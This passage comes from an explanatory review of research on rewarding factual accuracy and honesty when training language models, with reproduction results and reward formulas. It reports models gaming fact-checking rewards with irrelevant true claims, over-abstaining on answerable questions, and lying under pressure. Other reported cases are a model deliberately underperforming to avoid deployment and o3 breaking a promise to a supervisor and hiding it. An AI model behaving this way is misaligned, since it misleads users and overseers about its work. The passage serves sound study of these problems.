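The first part is precision with a small adjustment, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful. The adjustment matters for short answers. The single correct sentence about elections scores 1/2, the same as the detailed answer with four correct claims out of seven. An answer with five claims, all correct, scores 5/6.

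A model can exploit the first part by adding true statements that nobody asked for. If the detailed election answer also gave ten correct facts about the history of the Constitution, its score would rise from 0.50 to 14/18, or 0.78, without any of the wrong numbers being corrected. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model described him as an immigration attorney, stated that it lacked details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

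They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of the three parts. The table shows averages over the six test sets. The last column shows how a GPT-4o judge compared each model's answers with the original model's.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
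| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but the judge preferred the model's answers in only 43.5% of comparisons. This reward didn't measure relevance, which got worse. Rewarding detail as well made the problem more severe, since general facts on related subjects raised both the precision and detail scores. When the researchers added the relevance score instead, precision still rose by 23.1 points, only 1.6 points less than with precision alone, and the judge preferred the new model in 54.4% of comparisons.

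The reward produced only part of that gain. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the most accurate of ten answers it gave to each prompt, and this alone raised precision by 10.9 points. They also tried DPO after the same fine-tuning. DPO reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as reinforcement learning, but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. They chose the DPO pairs for precision without scoring relevance, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself made the answers more useful.

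Chen and colleagues used a different judge and a slower version of VeriScore for the final tests, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the quirks of one grader. But both versions of VeriScore work in much the same way, and no human checked the answers.

### An independent test of five methods

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce FLAME, FactAlign and Chen and colleagues' method (called FactGRPO in the paper). They also tested two methods for short questions, KnowRL and FAITH. They first followed each method's original set-up as closely as they could, but could not fully reproduce any of the published results.

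FLAME's effect on accuracy replicated best. In the 70-billion-parameter models that Amatya and colleagues retrained, ordinary preference training lowered the precision of biographies from 53.9% to 51.6%, which supports FLAME's claim that such training makes models less accurate. Full FLAME scored 54.2%, a gain of 2.6 points over ordinary training, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not replicate. A judge preferred FLAME to ordinary training in 37.7% of comparisons, far below the published 51.2%. Amatya and colleagues used a newer judge, and they had to use substitute reward models because Lin and colleagues had not released theirs. Either change could have lowered the figure.

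FactAlign's published model also did well, making 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the original Llama-3-8B on 190 prompts. When Amatya and colleagues trained a Gemma model with FactAlign's method, its F1 score fell by 2.6 points, but they had left out the general preference data. Huang and Chen had already reported that the method works poorly without that data.

A model's score can improve without the model giving more correct answers. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for a correct final answer and for supported claims in its reasoning, and gives it a smaller reward for declining to answer. In the paper's own test of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The share of correct answers stayed below 2%, so the model had replaced wrong answers with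 refusals. That can still help a user, since a refusal is usually better than a confident mistake.

When Amatya and colleagues tested the published KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions, it declined 93.0% of them, compared with 10.2% for the original model. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published improvement. But the KnowRL model gave only two correct answers in 35 attempts, compared with the original model's nine in 449.

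The team's own KnowRL training could go either way. With the settings in the released code, where the learning rate was ten times the one in the paper, the model ended up refusing almost everything. With the paper's settings and its supervised stage, refusals stayed near 0.2%. (Why a reward for abstaining has such different effects is a question about honesty as much as accuracy.)

### Five methods on one model

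Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested each in the same way. The table shows some of the results. "Original" is the model without any of the five methods, and the last two columns describe the biographies before any check for relevance.

| Method | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: declined | SimpleQA: wrong | TruthfulQA: correct | Claims per biography | Factual precision |
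|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

No method significantly improved the model overall, and two made it much worse on short questions. FactGRPO more than tripled the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, mainly because the model attempted questions it had previously declined. FAITH estimates from several sampled answers whether the model knows a fact, writes that estimate into the prompt, and rewards the model for responding accordingly. This is meant to teach the model when to refuse, but after training it stopped refusing altogether.

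The long answers had two exceptions, both on biographies and both after the researchers removed claims irrelevant to the prompt. FAITH's precision was significantly higher than the original model's (37.2% compared with 28.3%). But FAITH had trained on short answers, and its biographies averaged three words, so the higher precision is weak evidence of better accuracy. FactGRPO's F1 score rose from 0.325 to 0.342. This gain is more meaningful but very small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers changed K from 20 to 23.

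These results are only limited evidence against the methods, because the training was much lighter than in the original studies. FactGRPO had 400 steps of reinforcement learning, about a tenth of the published amount. It also changed only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, whereas Chen and colleagues had trained the whole model. In the team's first FactGRPO run, the model barely learned to earn the reward (the average rose by just 0.014), so its results can't show what the reward would do in full training.

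Most of the decline in performance on short questions happened before training with the fact-checking reward began. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the FactGRPO model declined only 41.6% of SimpleQA questions and answered only 23.6% of TruthfulQA questions correctly. For every method with a separate supervised stage, later training changed accuracy on these two tests by at most 0.7 points. The common benchmark therefore reflects the supervised stages more than the rewards.

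Light reinforcement learning can't explain the whole difference, however. Chen and colleagues reported a gain of about ten points on biographies from supervised fine-tuning alone, using 3,000 examples. Amatya and colleagues used the released examples and found almost no change. Differences in scoring may explain some of this gap. The same original model had a precision of 25.9% on biographies in the first study and 35.8% in the second, though the second tested biographies of more people.

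FLAME also had a disadvantage on the common benchmark. It is designed to train a model on its own answers to factual prompts, but Amatya and colleagues reused answers from Llama 2 70B to train the 8-billion-parameter model. According to FLAME, that could encourage false claims. The method's null result on this benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than the team's 70-billion-parameter reproduction, where it reduced errors.

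Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once in the shared test, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between runs. They contacted all five teams about differences between the teams' papers and released code. When they wrote their own paper, only the FAITH team had replied, supplying some missing training data and confirming that one configuration had been lost.

### True claims that don't answer the question

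Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. In one, the model said it had no information about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil and named some famous designers. The answer scored 0.93 on the precision part of the reward and zero on the relevance part. This model had been trained without the relevance score, but repeating the training with it made no measurable difference.

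The researchers call this reward hacking, and the answer does show how a model could exploit the reward. It's less clear that training caused the problem. Across the models that wrote long biographies, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained such claims, and FactGRPO was at the low end. Llama may simply tend to give general information when a name is unfamiliar. Rewarding this habit could strengthen it in longer training, as the experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest.

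### When the checker is wrong

A claim checker can reject a true claim because it didn't find the right page. Two of the reproduction's authors independently judged 300 claims using the search results and, for biographies, passages from Wikipedia. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections, so about a third of the rejected claims did have support. Precision scores may therefore be too low, and a reward based on them would sometimes penalise a model for making true claims.

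The source of evidence can also change which method looks best. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length. FLAME and FactGRPO had scored slightly below the original model with web evidence, but scored above it with Wikipedia, and FactGRPO's advantage was statistically significant.

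Other choices had large effects too. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on other factual prompts, though the human check suggests the filter removed too much. Replacing the judge on TruthfulQA changed up to a third of the labels, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the others. When the same claim extractor was run twice, it gave identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

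Such errors make small improvements hard to detect in a test, but they matter more in training because the model can learn from them. If the checker easily finds evidence about famous people but rarely about obscure ones, the model gets a higher reward for repeating well-documented facts and leaving out true ones that are hard to look up. A developer could detect this by having people check a sample of the claims the model has stopped making, as well as those it still makes.

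## What do models learn when honesty is rewarded?

A reward for accuracy can teach a model to guess instead of saying "I don't know." Suppose a program gives each answer 1 point if it is correct and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so training pushes the model to guess even when it will probably be wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance, abstaining is never the best strategy, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but under its guidelines "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that extra hallucination tests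 won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

Every model gets questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that, on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a well-calibrated model fresh from pre-training has an error rate of at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get roughly a fifth or more wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on those questions, but only if abstaining is sometimes rewarded.

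### When is it worth answering?

A developer can make abstaining worthwhile by charging for mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

p − c × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if

p > c / (1 + c)

The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure if c is 1, 75% sure if c is 3, and 90% sure if c is 9. A model that is 60% sure there are 538 electors gains 0.2 points on average by giving that answer when c is 1, but loses 0.6 when c is 3.

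For any three rewards, the threshold is (abstaining − wrong) ÷ (right − wrong). A scheme that gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake has a threshold of two thirds. Although it rewards abstaining, this scheme is equivalent to setting c to 2, because subtracting one point from every outcome gives +1, 0 and −2.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state such a confidence threshold in their instructions, as some school and university entrance exams have done. If the threshold is hidden, which model scores best depends on the penalty for wrong answers, as with GPT-4o and Claude on SimpleQA. If it is stated, a single model could in principle score best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough.

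The penalty doesn't reward honesty directly, because "I don't know" earns the same score whether or not the model knows the answer. Training meant to discourage bluffing can therefore also reward false claims of ignorance, much as harmlessness training can reward untrue refusals.

### Three levels of reward instead of two

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference it makes to score abstaining separately from wrong answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. One copy of each model received +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Another copy received the same scores, except that abstaining earned 0.

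When GRPO compares a wrong answer with an abstention, the two-level reward scores both −1, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-level reward scores the abstention higher. If the model also produces a correct answer, that answer scores highest, and the model abstained less on such questions as training went on.

The table shows averages over CRAG and three other question sets. In half the tests, the models also had documents from a search.

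| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama, with documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, from memory | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
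| | Two-level reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| | Two-level reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | Three-level reward | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The two-level reward always produced the most correct answers, but models trained with it almost never abstained. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by more than 60% in every setting. Correct answers increased only for Llama with documents and fell slightly or moderately elsewhere, so the models mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions, as the KnowRL model did.

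Which reward is better depends on how much harm wrong answers do. For Llama with documents, the three-level reward produces 7.8 fewer correct answers per hundred questions and 28.9 fewer wrong ones. It is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. Wei and colleagues mainly compare methods by a "truthfulness" score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The three-level reward optimises exactly this score, so the separate figures for correct and wrong answers are more informative.

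The model did learn something about when to abstain. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, Llama, when given documents, abstained 84.5% of the time after training with the three-level reward. After training with the two-level reward, it was wrong nearly every time.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining and tested Llama on CRAG with documents. The second column gives the threshold that the formula predicts.

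| Reward for abstaining | Predicted threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about one correct answer and seven or eight wrong ones per hundred questions. Raising it again removed six correct answers and fewer than four wrong ones. We should expect the second result from a threshold between 50% and 75%, since most of the answers a model gives up in that range would have been right.

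Another version of the reward targeted honesty more directly. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, labeled the question as one the model couldn't answer. For these questions, "I don't know" earned +1 and any other answer earned −1. Adding this to the three-level reward didn't help, and wrong answers on CRAG rose from 19.4% to 21.9%. Wei and colleagues suspect that these labels went out of date as the model changed during training.

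### Does telling a model about the penalty work?

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested whether models would abstain if they were told the penalty for a mistake, without being retrained. Eleven leading models answered school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions. They were told that they could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

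With a penalty of 100, a model that is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, so it would score higher by never answering. The models may have ignored the penalty or overestimated their chances of being right. Either way, stating the penalty wasn't enough. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, and newer ones may respond better.

Training with the penalty worked much better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, about 15% of its answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The models trained with penalties abstained on about 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, so they had learned to tell easy puzzles from hard ones.

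A harsher penalty could make a model too cautious. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around training step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. It may well have been able to solve many of the puzzles, in which case its "I don't know" was often false.

On harder mathematics problems, a larger Qwen model gave wrong answers 11.4% of the time with no penalty, 6.25% with a penalty of 1 and 2.75% with a penalty of 10. With the penalty of 1, the model lost few correct answers, and 87.6% of its answers were still correct. With the penalty of 10, it abstained on 34% of the problems and solved only about 63%.

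Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with varying penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt. This resembles the single model that Kalai and colleagues hope for, which would adjust to any stated threshold. The trained model's abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across models that each had a fixed penalty. For now, a developer who wants very cautious answers in medicine and bolder ones in homework help may need two models.

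Abstentions can also be used to decide when to try another model. When the most cautious mathematics model abstained, the researchers passed the problem to a slightly less cautious one, and so on. This chain solved 90.0% of the problems with an average of 1.58 attempts each. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the model with no penalty solved 91.1%. The full chain still got 10.0% wrong because its last model almost never abstains.

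### When does bluffing win?

In some tasks, a program can check one answer but not its opposite. For example, a test can prove that code has a bug, but passing a few tests doesn't prove that the code is correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when training rewards a model for giving the answer that the program can't check.

In their coding task, a model can call a program buggy and give an input that makes it fail. This earns r if the input works and nothing otherwise. The model can instead call the program correct, which always earns b. Calling a buggy program correct is a bluff. If the model's attempts to find a failing input succeed with probability p, an attempt earns p × r on average, so honesty should survive when

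p × r / b > 1

Suppose p is 0.7 and r is 1. If b is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4, so looking for the bug yields more reward. Raising b to 0.8 lowers the ratio to 0.875, and bluffing then yields more.

The penalty for wrong answers fits the same formula. Adding c to every reward changes the reward for a correct answer from +1 to 1 + c, for "I don't know" from 0 to c, and for a wrong answer from −c to 0. The guaranteed reward is then c, and the ratio exceeds 1 when p exceeds c/(1 + c). But here p is the starting model's average success rate over the whole task, so a model that has not yet learned to distinguish easy questions from hard ones may stop answering altogether. One model answered 70.1% of school mathematics problems correctly when it tried, so the predicted limit on the penalty is about 2.3. It kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it eventually abstained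 on nearly everything.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven set-ups: four versions of a logic task, two coding models and the mathematics model. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as honest answers on at most 20% of the relevant questions. In six set-ups, they found one ratio at which every run collapsed and a higher one at which none did. The predicted threshold of 1 fell between the two ratios in four of these set-ups, and in the other two, models avoided collapse slightly below 1. For both coding models, the two ratios were far apart, at 0.95 and 2.00, and many of the results come from a single run each. The evidence that a ratio above 1 is safe is stronger than the evidence that the threshold is exactly 1.

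Models below the threshold can recover their honesty because training with a checker improves their attempts. They recover if p rises enough before they stop trying, which is the "race" in the title. To test this explanation, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. On the easier logic task, with a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the checker recovered and ended 68–85% honest, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed. For a harder version with a ratio of 0.92, the researchers predicted in advance that each run with the checker had only a 4–13% chance of recovering. None of the three did, though they remained more honest than the lottery runs.

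The simple ratio misses another influence. Half the programs really are correct, and a model that learns to call those correct also becomes more likely to say so about buggy ones. Early in training, the condition for becoming more honest is therefore closer to

p × r / b > 1 + κ

where κ is the strength of this pull. It shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs. Some models above the threshold therefore became less honest before they recovered. (Strictly, p here gives more weight to questions on which the model still varies its verdict.)

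Increasing the reward for the honest verdict can also lead models to report many bugs that don't exist. With a reward ratio of 2, the two coding models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after training. With a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, down from 80% and 74% before training. They also found more real bugs, so a developer who measured honesty only on buggy programs would have seen an improvement.

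These experiments used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters and no more than 200 training steps, so larger models may behave differently. The results suggest starting training with a large reward for verified answers and reducing it later. On the harder logic task, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest after the researchers cut the reward. The same model trained with the smaller reward from the start fell to 4–15% before partly recovering.

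### Does a bluffing model know the truth?

Bottman and Oblomkov looked for signs of this inside ten collapsed logic models. Before reinforcement learning, they had trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell whether a statement followed from the given facts. After the collapse, the classifier still ranked true cases above false ones 92–99% of the time. But with its original cut-off, it classified 55–98% of the false cases as true, in line with the models' answers. The models' internal activity still contained the information needed to distinguish the cases, but it is less clear whether it still represented the false cases as false.

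The MASK benchmark tests whether models lie. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends someone to accept as true. For example, a model lies if it gives the 2020 US poverty rate as 11.4% under neutral questioning but writes 4% in a press release for a client who wants good news. If it gives 4% both times, it is mistaken but not lying.

The benchmark has about 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include asking a model to invent statistics, continue a draft containing falsehoods or defend a false claim it has already made. Among ten leading models from early 2025 or before, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Highly capable models tended to hold accurate beliefs more than 70% of the time, but none was openly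 honest in more than 46% of cases.

Rewarding factual accuracy could continue the pattern in which larger models knew more but lied more, because it can improve a model's knowledge without discouraging the model from contradicting that knowledge under pressure.

The lying rates need careful interpretation. Ren and colleagues don't count evasion as lying, so a model that dodged every question would have a lying rate of zero. They also infer intent to deceive from the situation instead of testing for it. The model sometimes misleads its user and sometimes helps its user mislead someone else, and the second may reflect too much obedience as well as dishonesty. Their automatic scoring agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150.

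### A reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty about conduct separately from other goals. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to produce a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

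A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and its score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If a model cheats on a coding test, it can keep its reward for passing and earn another for admitting that it cheated. If admitting it lowered the reward for passing, the model would have a reason to hide the cheating.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model might not deceive the second judge too. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, honesty still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. True confessions should be easy to support. A model that rigged a test can point to the line of code that did it, whereas solving the original problem honestly may have been very hard.

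An experiment with a weak judge supports this argument. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. During training, the judge became worse at detecting such failures in the answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

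OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all cases, not just those in which it misbehaved. The model would then have hidden one failure in ten if it misbehaved 44% of the time, but four in ten if it misbehaved 11% of the time.

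A later comparison by Barak and colleagues found that when the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly right even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an instruction, where before it had often said it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, where the model had reason to believe that a score above 50% would stop its developers from deploying it, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. In most of the missed cases, it admitted the wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to avoid a high score.

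Confessions don't correct the answer. OpenAI says they "do not prevent bad behavior", and a user who sees only the answer gets no warning. They also can't reveal mistakes the model hasn't noticed, which is why most missed confessions occurred. If the assistant in the election example had falsely claimed to have searched Google, a good confession would include that, but if it sincerely believed there were 270 electors, its confession could be completely honest and still leave the error uncorrected.

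The judge doesn't need a record of what really happened, so Barak and colleagues hope to add confessions to all of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. They don't expect confessions to replace monitoring of a model's written reasoning. In a confession the model answers set questions, so it may leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. In many of their tests, a monitor that saw the reasoning also did better than one that saw the confession.

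### Honesty that depends on the grader

Even if a reward makes a model honest in training, the model may have learned to be honest only when it expects honesty to be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this by changing what models believed about their grader.

The researchers used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, so the models had no examples of misconduct to imitate.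 Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but the models might have recognised it as a test.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
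| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise less often in the first case, when the company's leaders wanted honesty, whereas a model that followed its developers' wishes would have kept it more often. In one example, the model recalled in its reasoning that the leaders treated any broken commitment as a failure, then concluded that a grader would probably run the tests. It made the promise and broke it without telling the user.

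The late version also changed its behaviour much more than the early one in a second test, where it could complete a task by falsifying reports to a regulator. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding-style choices. Over training, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, while their handling of conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The researchers examined whether later versions had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the results.

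This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. It is weaker evidence about models on the market, because these versions had no safety training and the honesty tests covered only one family of models. The original training also didn't specifically reward honesty, so the study doesn't show what a model learns from abstention rewards or confessions.

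The same method could help test models trained to confess. Confessions carry a particular risk because the system message that requests one also shows the model when honesty will be scored. Developers could give two copies of such a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty, then compare their confessions and their ordinary answers. If the copies were about equally honest, the training would be more likely to have produced a lasting disposition to be honest. A large gap would suggest that the model had learned to respond to the scoring.

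## How does the way scores are combined change the result?

A developer who scores one answer for both helpfulness and accuracy has to combine the two scores into a single reward, and the rule for combining them can change which answer gets the highest reward. OpenAI could keep a confession's honesty score separate from the answer's reward because the model wrote the confession and the answer as two outputs.

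The detailed account of US elections scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for accuracy, and the shorter one scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.95 for accuracy. "I don't know" would score perhaps 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for accuracy, since it contains nothing false.

### A weighted sum

The simplest rule adds the scores:

reward = helpfulness + w × accuracy

With w at 0.5, the detailed answer earns 1.10 and the shorter one 1.175, so the shorter one wins. But if the model adds another useful example to the detailed answer, raising its helpfulness to 1.0, that answer earns 1.20 and wins with every wrong number still in place. Under a weighted sum, a sufficiently helpful answer can win despite its inaccuracy.

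In return, any improvement raises the reward, even correcting one number while the others stay wrong, so the model nearly always has something to learn from. This way of combining scores is reasonable for trading brevity against detail but poor for handling the dose of a medicine, since clear writing doesn't make up for a wrong dose.

### A gate

With a gate, one score replaces another below a threshold. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, gives the rule that Meta used in PPO:

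- reward = safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or the safety score is below 0.15
- reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Suppose a guide to making a bomb scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.2 and 0.9. The guide's combined score is its safety score, 0.05. The refusal's is its safety score, 0.9, if Meta had tagged the prompt, and its helpfulness score, 0.2, if not. The refusal scores higher in both cases, and making the guide more helpful would not raise its combined score.

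How well a gate works depends on how accurate its score is. In Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. Tagging risky prompts makes up for some of the misses, because the safety score then applies to those prompts whatever its value. A developer could similarly tag prompts that call for facts, as FLAME does.

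An accuracy gate with a threshold of 0.5 would give the detailed election answer a reward of 0.4 and the shorter one 0.7. Above the threshold, accuracy does not affect the reward. If the model corrects one number and the detailed answer's accuracy rises to 0.55, its reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9, so it scores higher than the shorter one despite its remaining errors.

Raising the threshold can give a failing answer a higher reward than a passing one. At a threshold of 0.9, an answer with an accuracy of 0.89 gets 0.89, while the shorter election answer passes and gets only its helpfulness score of 0.7. Meta's low cut-off mostly avoids this problem because a failing answer gets less than 0.15. A strict gate therefore needs to give failing answers a low fixed reward, such as zero. But with a threshold of 0.98, both election answers get zero and "I don't know" gets the highest reward, 0.1. The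 model would learn to abstain when it could have given an answer that was 95% accurate.

### A constraint with an adjustable penalty

A developer may find it easier to say how many errors are acceptable than to say how much helpfulness an error is worth. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, took this approach to harm. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score the "cost" of an answer, which is above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. The policy then trains for the highest average helpfulness that keeps the average cost under a limit:

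reward = helpfulness − λ × cost

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

The penalty λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under, at a speed set by the constant α. In the first round of training, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01, so an average cost 0.5 above the limit would have raised λ by about 0.5% at each update.

For accuracy, the cost can be the share of an answer's claims that are false, with an average limit of 20%. The detailed election answer has a cost of 0.6 and the shorter one 0.05. When λ is 0.1, they score 0.84 and 0.695, so the detailed answer scores higher and the average cost stays above the limit. When λ is 1, they score 0.30 and 0.65, so the shorter answer scores higher. If the model started with an even split between the two answers and β is 0.1, λ settles at about 0.54, where the model gives the detailed answer 27% of the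 time and just meets the limit.

The adjustable penalty guards against excessive caution, because λ falls when the model makes fewer errors than the limit allows. A very low limit still encourages abstention, since "I don't know" counts as no error. The limit also applies to the average, so perfect answers about history could offset many false ones about medicine. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to meet the limit, but used the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that their method doesn't guarantee that the average meets the limit either.

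Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. The share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. Each round used new preference data, and the last two added prompts that researchers had written to attack the model, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the adjustable penalty.

They also compared the method with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and those of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the results below those of the adjustable penalty. In theory, a fixed penalty equal to the final value of λ should lead to the same policy. The adjustable penalty's advantage probably comes from finding a good value automatically or from changing it during training. A fixed penalty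 of 3 might have done as well.

The study didn't score accuracy separately. Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety was one of the 14 kinds of harm that raters looked for, so a false statement about chemistry or history might not have counted at all.

In *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026) adjust the balance for each prompt instead of using one penalty for all prompts. The model writes several answers, and a judge scores them for a quality such as safety or freedom from hallucination. Training emphasises that quality more when the scores are low or uneven. If nearly all the answers score badly, the model is trained on a refusal or "I don't know" instead. This makes sense for questions the model can't answer, but it depends on the judge being accurate. Amatya and colleagues found that automatic fact-checkers often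 reject true claims, so a model trained with one could learn to abstain on questions it can answer correctly.

### A bonus only for correct answers

The last rule makes the reward for everything else depend on correctness:

reward = correct × (1 + w × helpfulness)

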